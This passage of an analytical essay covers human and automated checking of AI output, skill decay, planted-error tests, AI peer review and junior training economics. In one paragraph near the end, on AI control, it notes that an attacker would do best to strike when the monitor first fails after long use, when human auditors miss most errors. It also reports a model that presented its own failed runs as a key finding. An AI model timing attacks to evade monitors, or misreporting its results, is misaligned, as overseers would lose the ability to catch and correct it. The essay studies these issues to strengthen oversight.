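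If the reviewers' evidence and the checker's evidence are independent, their squared *d′* values add. The square is 2.71 for the reviewers alone and 8.96 for the reviewers with the checker, so the checker contributes 6.25. People with no special training would score 0.25 on the same squared scale in this example, which leaves 2.46 for the reviewers' expertise.

By the same arithmetic, the reviewers would need a *d′* of 2.926, or 8.31 units of expertise, to detect 90 percent of errors without the checker at the same false-alarm rate. That is about 3.4 times the expertise they have. An easier option for the lender is to accept more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the reviewers would detect 78.9 percent of errors without learning anything new, though they would also send back one good memo in five.

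### Tests with planted errors

In most offices, nobody knows what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that experts have already verified, as software testers have done for decades. The lender could take 200 sound memos, remove the leases from some, misstate the interest in others, and see which ones its analysts flag.

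The lender would have to test its analysts with and without the automated checker, and score the checker alone on the same memos. If analysts use the checker's evidence fully and it doesn't overlap with their own, their squared *d′* with the checker should equal the sum of their squared *d′* alone and the checker's. Suppose Nadia's squared *d′* is 2 alone, the checker's is 6, and with the checker she reaches 6.5 instead of 8. Either her evidence mostly overlaps with the checker's, or she has stopped using her own judgment when the checker is there, which is automation bias. It isn't possible to tell which from the score alone.

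Repeating the test on recent work can also show that a checker has got worse. For example, the lender might start financing shipping companies, which the checker handles badly, and no crash or warning would reveal the problem.

With 100 faulty cases and 100 good ones, the standard error of *d′* in the example is about 0.25. This is easily precise enough to distinguish the reviewers' current skill from the skill they would need to catch 90 percent of errors, but far too imprecise to detect a typical loss of skill from one period to the next. To detect that loss, an employer would need to wait longer between tests, use more cases or combine many people's results. Using 400 good cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating a low false-alarm rate.

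A planted-error test also measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If the lender wants to know what will happen when the checker fails, it should test people on the cases they would then face. A checker may fail because the work has become unfamiliar, so good results on ordinary furniture shops would be falsely reassuring.

### Why a better checker can weaken the people behind it

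Suppose the lender buys a second AI system to check the first one's memos. Nadia and her colleagues still review the memos, but the second system catches most of the errors. Gan and Gan model how much human skill an organisation in this position would choose to keep.

Their central point is that skill is worth less while a good checker is running. The table uses their formulas and the reviewers from the earlier example to show how much detection improves if the reviewers gain one more unit of expertise.

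| Automated checker's contribution to squared *d′* | Errors detected | Errors detected with one more unit of skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 61% |
| 6.25 | 91% | 93% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The extra skill lets a worker catch 11 more errors in every hundred without a checker, but only about one more in a thousand with the best checker. Training costs the same in both cases, so an organisation with a better checker has less reason to pay for it.

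In the simulation, the reviewers lose 15 percent of their expertise each period unless they practise or train. The organisation can have them do some of the work by hand, which is slow, or pay for dedicated training. A working checker has a 3 percent chance of breaking down in the next period. Once down, it has an 88 percent chance of staying down for another period, so it's out of action a fifth of the time. The organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors, so neither carelessness nor bad incentives can explain what it does.

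| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Expertise after a long spell with the checker working | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

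While the checker works, 86.8 percent of errors are detected with the weakest checker and 99.3 percent with the best. But when the checker first fails after working for a long time, reviewers who had the best one detect only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for those who had the weakest. People with no special training would detect about 13 percent. Most of the damage comes at the start of the outage, because the organisation begins to rebuild its skills immediately.

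These numbers come from a simulation whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration. No real organisation has been shown to lose skill at this rate or to this extent. The simulation shows that a sensible organisation could end up in this position.

Letting some skills decline could also be the right choice. Over a long period that includes outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. During the outages themselves, the organisation with the best checker misses more, at 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. A lender that only wants to minimise its average losses should still buy the best checker and accept the loss of some skills.

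An organisation that can't risk a very bad month may instead want to guarantee a minimum level of skill. Requiring enough skill to detect at least half of all errors in any outage adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it adds about 15 percent, an expense that is hard to justify when the checker's results are excellent in normal times.

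Bad incentives reduce expertise and error detection further. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps 0.57 units of expertise instead of 2.46, and detects 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent when the checker fails. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with individual workers, who may paste AI output when their employer would prefer them to check it.

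### When skill and the checker help each other

The result depends on people's expertise adding evidence even while the checker works. In Singh and colleagues' model, by contrast, human skill matters only when the AI fails. A checker that performs better when it works wouldn't by itself make skill less valuable in that model, because skill adds nothing at those times.

It also depends on the checker and human skill being substitutes, meaning that more of one makes extra units of the other less useful. In Gan and Gan's model, they can be complements, where more of one makes extra units of the other more useful, only when the false-alarm limit is strict (below about 2.3 percent) and the detection rate is under one half.

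Suppose reviewers may raise false alarms on only 1 percent of good memos. By the paper's formulas, reviewers with a squared *d′* of 0.5 detect about 5 percent of errors. One more unit of skill raises that to about 14 percent, a gain of 8 points. If a weak checker has already added 1 unit, the same extra skill raises detection from about 14 to 23 percent, a gain of 9 points. Without the checker, most faulty memos fall so far short of the strict threshold for flagging that a little more evidence makes no difference. The checker brings them closer, so the extra skill moves more of them past the threshold.

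This exception probably won't matter for good tools. If a checker can catch at least half of the errors when backed only by untrained people, improving it reduces the incentive to keep expertise, however strict the limit on false alarms is.

However, real tools can complement skill in ways the model leaves out. A checker might report that a company's debt "may be understated" without giving a reason. An analyst who knows about leases could find the problem in minutes, while one who doesn't might approve the memo anyway. Gan and Gan recognise that some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, and their test can detect this because the checker would add more to the squared *d′* of skilled people than of unskilled people. If the lender found this, it would have good reason to invest in both its analysts and the checker.

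The model also assumes that skills fade without practice. The Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies give some reason to doubt that established experts lose much skill within a few months or years. If the manager's skill is equally durable, the lender has less to worry about. Even where skills do fade, cheap, effective training could replace the lost practice.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

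A lender might plan to retrain its analysts if the checker fails, but training takes time, and memos will keep arriving in the meantime.

Gan and Gan illustrate this with a simple calculation, which I'll put in months. It uses a separate set of invented numbers from the simulation. Suppose the reviewers need a capability of 1 to catch enough errors and lose 10 percent of their capability each month. The checker fails in January. The lender starts training that day, but the training has no effect until May, four months later. If the reviewers start with exactly 1, their capability is

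- January: 1
- February: 0.9
- March: 0.81
- April: 0.729

They meet the requirement in January and fall short for the next three months. To still have 1 in April, they must start with a stock *K* such that

*K* × 0.9³ = 1, so *K* = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

The exponent is 3, not 4, because the reviewers haven't lost any skill yet in January. On the day the checker fails, the lender therefore needs about 37 percent more skill than the job requires. If training took seven months to work, the lender would need 88 percent more.

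The true reserve could be smaller. Reviewers who suddenly have to check everything by hand may keep their skills by doing so, and trainees who started in the autumn may be ready by February. The lender might also borrow experts from another firm or stop approving loans until the checker is back. A month's delay on a furniture chain's loan is annoying but tolerable, whereas a hospital or a power grid often can't wait.

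### Proofs that a computer can check

This matters less if machines can check the output reliably, as they increasingly can in mathematics. In November 2026, the mathematician Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that the proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to understand the argument to confirm that the conclusion follows.

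The program that checks the steps could have bugs too. In 2026, AI models found several bugs in Lean's core and in other proof checkers. Mathematicians checked the Riemann proof with a program that Breitner had just built, which comes with a formal proof of correctness. Breitner hadn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

This kind of checking is also becoming routine. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses AI to verify his papers in Lean and gives instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model.

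People still have to check that the computer proved the right thing. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-written code needs further tests before a reader can rely on the phrase in the title. The post, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that the code for around 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

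A reader who relied only on a successful Lean check would have been misled about those papers. But comparing two statements takes far less time than following a long proof, so the check has removed most of the human work. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

### Work that has no proof

Proof-checking software such as Lean can't verify a credit memo, because whether a company can afford more debt depends on judgments about its customers, managers and the economy. Much office work depends on similar judgments. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested how well models do such work by giving them tasks its own staff do.

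In its October 2026 test, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about as much context as a new employee would, and one attempt with no human help. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that needed broader judgment.

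Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The researchers would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. A person still had to find and fix each mistake.

One of the mistakes shows how much a checker may need to know. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who knew how such experiments work would suspect the limit at once, but a checker without that knowledge might have accepted the finding and reported it as a main result.

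A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* on a test of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

Epoch applied its own standards, and the models are improving quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The same will probably happen with more tasks.

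Until then, workers who submit everything unedited will submit some work that isn't good enough. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which models from late 2025 produced work usable without edits in about 65 percent of tasks. Today's models would do better, but users still have to know which tasks need edits.

### Could AI do the checking instead?

A model that can't yet do a job to a professional standard may still be better than a professional at finding faults in the work. The strongest evidence comes from academic peer review. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 papers that scholars had submitted to a Harvard service for feedback. The service had paid experts well to review the same papers, and former journal editors considered the experts' reviews among the best they had seen.

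The AI reviews scored higher than the human reviews on every criterion. They cited no made-up sources and contained incorrect claims about a third as often. The main judge was another AI model, GPT-5.5, which could have favoured AI writing, so King and Worthington also tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Former journal editors judged a sample and also preferred the AI reviews in most cases, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

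Earlier comparisons of AI and human reviews had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. But models have improved since, and some are now stronger than Opus 4.8. If Nadia can only choose between sending a memo unread and asking a second model to look for mistakes, she should ask the second model.

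Adding a person to a good AI checker may not help either. Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, though most of those experiments used older and simpler systems. If Nadia overrules a checker much better than she is, she'll mostly add errors.

This evidence does not yet show that a lender can do without human checking. King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors improved their papers after reading the AI reviews. A low rate of incorrect claims is also more like a low false-alarm rate than a high hit rate. Measuring the share of a paper's errors that a reviewer catches requires knowing what the errors are, so tests with planted errors would be very useful here.

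Two models may also miss the same error. If both learned from material that treats leases as ordinary rent, the second will approve the first one's memo because it makes the same mistake. Adding their squared *d′* scores would then give the wrong result, because the second model does nothing to catch that error. Gan and Gan point out that a person can miss it too, if she relies on the same faulty reference as the model.

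Errors are a more serious problem if an AI system might be causing them on purpose. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards that should work even against such a system, have proposed having a weaker but trusted model choose suspicious outputs for people to audit. Their analysis assumes that an audit always exposes an attack. Gan and Gan instead model auditors whose skill can fade, so the safeguard can weaken even if the monitor and the number of audits stay the same. An attacker would do best to wait until the automated monitor fails after working for a long time. At that point, the simulated reviewers with the best checker miss 78.5 percent of errors. To catch 99 percent of attempts during an outage at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, reviewers would need over six times the expertise that the organisation with the middle checker keeps. Suspending the AI system until the monitor is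 back might be more practical.

The lender may well end up giving AI most of the checking of ordinary credit memos. A sensible way to decide would be to give people and models the same planted-error test and compare their scores. But whoever writes the test has to know which errors to plant. If nobody at the lender knows that leases can count as debt, nobody will think to remove them from a memo, and the checker will pass without being tested on that error.

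## Employers, junior work and the supply of future experts

Nadia's manager will retire one day, and the lender will then need someone else who knows when a store lease counts as debt. The lender never used to plan for this, because junior analysts had to write the routine memos and some became experts after writing enough of them. If the model writes the memos, the lender saves money immediately but has to get its future experts some other way.

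Suppose that having Nadia write her own memos for a year would cost the lender $10,000 in extra time, and would make her work worth $4,000 more in each of the next ten years. The total benefit would be $40,000. But if she leaves after two years, the lender gets at most $8,000 of it, so it does better by letting her paste in AI output. Nadia then loses the part of the other $32,000 that would have gone into her pay, and her later employers lose the rest.

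Economists call this an externality, because the lender makes the decision and most of the harm falls on others. If every lender decides the same way, in ten years they will all struggle to find experienced analysts, because none of them will have trained any.

Nadia could fix the problem by accepting a little over $2,000 less pay for the year, which is how Becker expected workers to pay for portable skills. But the lender may have fixed salary bands, she may not be able to afford the pay cut, or she may not realise she's missing anything.

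### Paying for training with routine work

Employers have trained juniors, even though they might leave, because juniors earn money for them while they learn. In *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. That income lets the firm recover the cost of training her before she can take her skills elsewhere. If AI reviews the contracts, her work brings in much less money to cover that cost.

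Garicano and Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), they assume that the junior can't afford to pay for training up front and can't credibly promise to pay later. The senior therefore teaches slowly and profits from the junior's work in the meantime. AI raises the minimum a junior must be able to do before she's useful. It can also raise the most she can produce once she's fully trained.

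AI's effect on junior training depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above *e* (about 2.718), training juniors is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter and could collapse as AI advances further.

A simplified version of the model shows where *e* comes from. A junior who has learned a share *x* of the job produces *x* a year, and the senior keeps all of it until training ends. She can leave at any time and live off what she already knows, so the senior has to hold enough back to make staying worthwhile. With an interest rate *r*, the most the senior can have taught her at any point is

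*x* = *e*^(−*r* × years of training left)

If training lasts *T* years, the senior's total profit in today's money is then

*T* × *e*^(−*rT*)

At an interest rate of 10 percent, the senior earns the most from a ten-year training, which brings in 3.7 years' worth of a trained person's output, compared with 3.0 for five years and 3.3 for fifteen. In a ten-year training, *x* starts at 1/*e*, so the senior teaches about 37 percent of the job at the start and the rest gradually.

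If AI can do only 30 percent of the job, the junior is useful from the first day and the bargain still works. If AI can do 60 percent, the senior has to teach her at least that much of the job before she's useful, and can then profit from only about five years of her training.

A better model can therefore threaten training even while it makes experts more productive. If the model's memos are worth $50,000 a year and a trained analyst using it produces $200,000, the analyst's output is worth 4 times the model's. If an upgrade raises these figures to $100,000 and $250,000, the analyst's output is worth only 2.5 times the model's.

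By the same logic, faster learning also has a drawback for employers. According to Kellogg Insight, associates who start on advanced work finish their training sooner, so partners have less time to profit from them. To offset this, juniors could agree to lower pay after training, or governments could offer grants and loans. Rayo would prefer that universities bring students above the level of AI before they start work.

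### Who juniors learn from

Training can get worse even if every junior keeps a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and become exactly as skilled as that expert. Many would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no money and can't borrow against their future skill, so the most they can offer is to work for no wage.

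Here is what happens with the numbers from one of Ide's examples, for every 100 experts and 100 novices.

1. Each expert who produces anything needs 1.7 novices, so only the best 59 experts take novices on.
2. Machines that are twice as productive as novices take over some of the routine tasks, and each expert now needs only 1.2 novices. The best experts take on fewer, and 24 weaker experts who used to have none can now hire. All 100 novices still have work.
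3. Output rises by 68 percent at once. The machines make existing teams 41 percent more productive, and the newly active experts raise the total by another 19 percent.
4. The average novice now has a mentor who is 16 percent less skilled, so the next generation of experts is 16 percent less skilled than it would otherwise have been. The same thing happens again in every later generation.

Compared with an economy that didn't automate, output after *t* generations is

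1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84^*t*

| Generations since automation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no automation | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Nobody gets worse in absolute terms, but output grows by about 10 percent per generation after automation, rather than the 30 percent it would have grown without automation.

Whether the early gains justify the later losses depends on how heavily the future is discounted. Ide discounts each generation by the equivalent of 4 percent a year for ten years. At that rate, by Ide's formulas, the discounted total over all generations is about a sixth lower with automation, before the cost of the machines. At 5 percent a year, it's about 7 percent higher. Because one percentage point reverses the result, it's a weak reason to restrict AI, though it's a good reason to look at who trains juniors.

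Automation can also improve learning in this framework. If machines free up enough of the best experts' time, those experts can run more projects and take on more novices in total. Automating tasks that teach nothing, such as formatting a memo's tables, doesn't slow learning. New technology can also create junior work. Ide notes that spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but created new tasks for junior analysts, such as standardising data and auditing complex formulas.

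The evidence that a first job matters is fairly good. Ide cites a study by Oyer in which economists who graduated into a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research. Emanuel and others found that younger engineers who worked near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. But so far the evidence that AI is moving juniors to worse mentors consists of anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms. The main version of the model also leaves out anything Nadia could learn from the AI.

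### Workers who can leave

Singh and colleagues model an employer who decides how much work to route through a person instead of leaving it to AI. They assume that the AI does the work better whenever it functions, so involving the person reduces output now. But the person builds or keeps skills that the employer needs when the AI fails.

An employer whose workers can't leave gives the least skilled the most practice, because they are furthest behind the AI and gain the most from practising. Nadia would benefit from working there. But if workers can move and employers can't compete on pay, jobs that build skill attract better applicants. The chance to build skill matters most for workers whose skills are already close to the AI's, because their extra skill is worth the most in the labour market. The lender might then give the practice to an analyst with five years' experience and let Nadia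 paste in the AI's output unedited.

Becker's argument suggests that mobility discourages employers from training people. Singh and colleagues find that mobility does discourage training when workers care little about how much a job teaches them, but not necessarily when they care a lot. One of two identical firms can invest in skills while the other hires from the same pool of workers.

In this model, AI that fails less often can increase or reduce training. It makes a human fallback less necessary, but workers learn best alongside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails. When AI produces better work, employers who compete for workers provide more training, partly because Singh and colleagues assume that people learn more when the AI is further ahead of them. The trials give only mixed support for this assumption. Lira and colleagues' participants learned from a letter that was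 much better than their own, but Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less with an assistant that could solve the whole task.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes "frontier apprenticeship", in which juniors do some of the work that AI can't yet handle, unaided, and the employer accepts lower quality for now. The employer would give up less quality if it could keep the juniors' practice work separate from what it delivers. Nadia could write her own memo for a difficult company, and the lender could send out a better one that her manager wrote with the model, though it would still have to pay for her time.

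### Too few people to check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that a shortage of human checking will limit how much economies gain from AI. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because verification takes human time and experience. AI therefore produces more and more work that is too expensive to check. Companies will often use the unchecked work anyway, because they keep the profit while other people bear part of the risk.

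Two processes reduce the supply of people who can check AI output. In the first, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop", automating routine work leaves fewer future experts because people build expertise by doing that work. In the second, the "Codifier's Curse", experts turn what they know into data that trains their replacements. Nadia's manager would be doing this if he wrote down his rules about leases for the model.

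This argument's weakest assumption is that checking has to stay expensive. Computers already check mathematical proofs, and AI reviewers outscored well-paid human experts in King and Worthington's comparison. Catalini and colleagues answer that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because models can miss the same errors. Employers could plant errors to measure how serious this problem is.

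Catalini and colleagues also write that AI can generate practice cases, which could help people master a job sooner. If it does this well enough, the loss of routine work may not reduce the number of experts.

### When losing the easy tasks helps

Automation can also increase the expertise a job requires. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the simple tasks, the remaining job demands more expertise, fewer people can do it, and pay rises. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls. Consistent with this, they found that wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation had removed simple tasks, and the opposite where it had removed expert ones.

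Between 1980 and 2018, for example, computers took over many of the tasks of bookkeepers and accounting clerks. Employment in those jobs fell by a third, but real hourly wages rose by nearly 40 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Nadia's job could change in the same way if the model handles the layout and the ratios and she judges the debts.

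This is a strong objection to the idea that automation always makes skill less valuable, but it doesn't answer the worry about training. Higher pay gives people more reason to gain the expertise these jobs demand, but beginners may have practised on the simple tasks that were automated. The bookkeepers' results could also come partly from less skilled clerks leaving the occupation, which would raise average pay without anyone learning more.

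AI may come to do more complex tasks too. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson expect a mix of two effects: AI could make many people's expertise less valuable and a few people's more valuable, and it could open up jobs in law, health care and software to people with suitable training and good tools.

AI could train juniors faster than routine work did. The lender could train Nadia on the same old loans it could use to test her manager. She could judge five companies a day from their original accounts, then read a model's explanation of what she missed. In four months she would have judged about 400 companies and learned what happened to each. Her manager may have written fewer than 400 memos in his first five years.

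Kumar and colleagues' coaching trial shows that AI feedback can teach people something quickly, and the support agents improved over months of using an AI tool. But no trial has followed juniors for long enough to see whether this kind of practice turns them into experts. Employers would also face the same externality, because the practice uses Nadia's time and she can take the skill to another employer.

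### Junior hiring so far

All of these models assume that somebody hires the junior. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied this with résumés and job adverts from more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, under 4 percent of the sample but about 16 percent of its employment.

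Junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters by about 9 percent relative to the other firms within six quarters, while the trend for senior employment didn't change. The adopters reduced junior employment mainly by hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. Their adverts for junior jobs also became less likely to list tasks that AI can do.

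The timing is odd, though, because the decline began in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and most of these firms hadn't yet advertised for an AI specialist. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. If they were too optimistic, the decline could be temporary. Another analysis partly avoids the timing problem by measuring changes at each firm relative to the date of its first advert for an AI specialist. It shows no decline before the advert and a fall of about 8 percent eight quarters after it.

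Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI (those with the most tasks that language models could do) fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

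Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Young workers' employment fell behind mainly where people use AI to replace tasks, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, so there was no sign of mass unemployment.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped hiring, which could explain at least some of this. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that juniors at firms that adopted AI were more sensitive to interest rates.

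Two other objections are harder to dismiss. Some differences between exposed and less exposed occupations appeared before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education each occupation requires. That could mean graduates are struggling for some other reason, or that AI is replacing what they learn at university.

The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of analysis. They don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. Other research is mixed too. Ide cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found widespread chatbot use in Denmark but little measurable effect on earnings.

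AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American occupations. Two very different sources of data both show a decline for junior workers but not for senior ones. How much of that decline AI caused is still unclear.

### Why hiring doesn't measure learning

Employers can hire fewer juniors and still produce as many experts if they train those juniors better. Suppose the lender used to hire ten analysts a year, and six of them became good at judging credit. If it now hires eight and trains them well enough that three-quarters succeed, it still gets six. In one extension of Ide's model, experts with fewer novices can give each one more attention and so teach them better.

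Hiring could also stay the same while junior workers learn far less. If the lender hires ten analysts and all of them paste in AI output unedited, the payroll data will still show ten young people in work. The same problem arises in Ide's example, where every novice keeps a job but the average mentor gets worse.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors at firms that adopted AI became slightly more likely to be promoted. These juniors may have learned faster, or the firms may have promoted a larger share of a smaller group. A better study would test how well juniors work without AI when they start and again a few years later, and record who supervised them. It should include people who couldn't get a junior job, since they may have lost the most.

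### When good work stops revealing skill

When analysts submit memos written with AI, the lender can no longer rely on memo quality to decide whom to promote. Memo quality was a useful guide only because bad analysts found good memos hard to write. Suppose half the analysts are good at judging credit. Without AI, 80 percent of the good analysts and 20 percent of the others write a good memo, so the writer of a good memo has an 80 percent chance of being a good analyst. With AI, 95 percent of the good analysts and 90 percent of the others submit a good memo, and that chance falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 percent, barely above the 50 percent chance for an analyst picked at random.

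On Freelancer.com, most AI-written cover letters went out within a minute. Cui and colleagues found that before the site introduced its letter-writing tool, a letter one standard deviation better tailored to the advert's wording had about a 17 percent higher chance of winning the job. The tool helped weaker writers most, which narrowed the differences between letters.

After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past jobs and reviews, and the link between these scores and callbacks strengthened by 22 percent.

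The link with callbacks weakened by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for other letters. This suggests that employers trusted good letters less, including some that people had written themselves. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so some of the other letters probably came from ChatGPT. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly, perhaps because they knew what letters used to look like.

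The change was smaller than these percentages suggest. Even before the tool was introduced, tailoring explained less than 0.03 percent of the variation in callbacks, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. A manager can probably learn more about a writer from a credit memo than from a cover letter, so an employer could lose more when memos stop being informative.

Schools and universities have a similar problem. Fan describes a learning platform where, after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones.

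Relying on work history favours people who already have some. A newcomer to Freelancer.com could once write an unusually thoughtful letter to make up for having no reviews. If employers now ignore the letter, she has to get her first job some other way before she can start building a history. Graduates who apply to the lender may face the same difficulty at a time when it's hiring fewer of them.

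If nobody can see that Nadia has become better at judging credit, she also has less reason to put in the effort. Singh and colleagues' hopeful result, that employers compete for workers by offering better training, depends on the labour market rewarding skill. But hidden skill can also give employers a reason to train workers. Singh and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and Pischke showing that employers may pay for training in portable skills when wages rise by less than those skills are worth. If other lenders can't tell that Nadia is good, they won't bid up her pay, and her own employer can keep more of the return from training her. Her employer would first have to test her without the model to find out that she's good.
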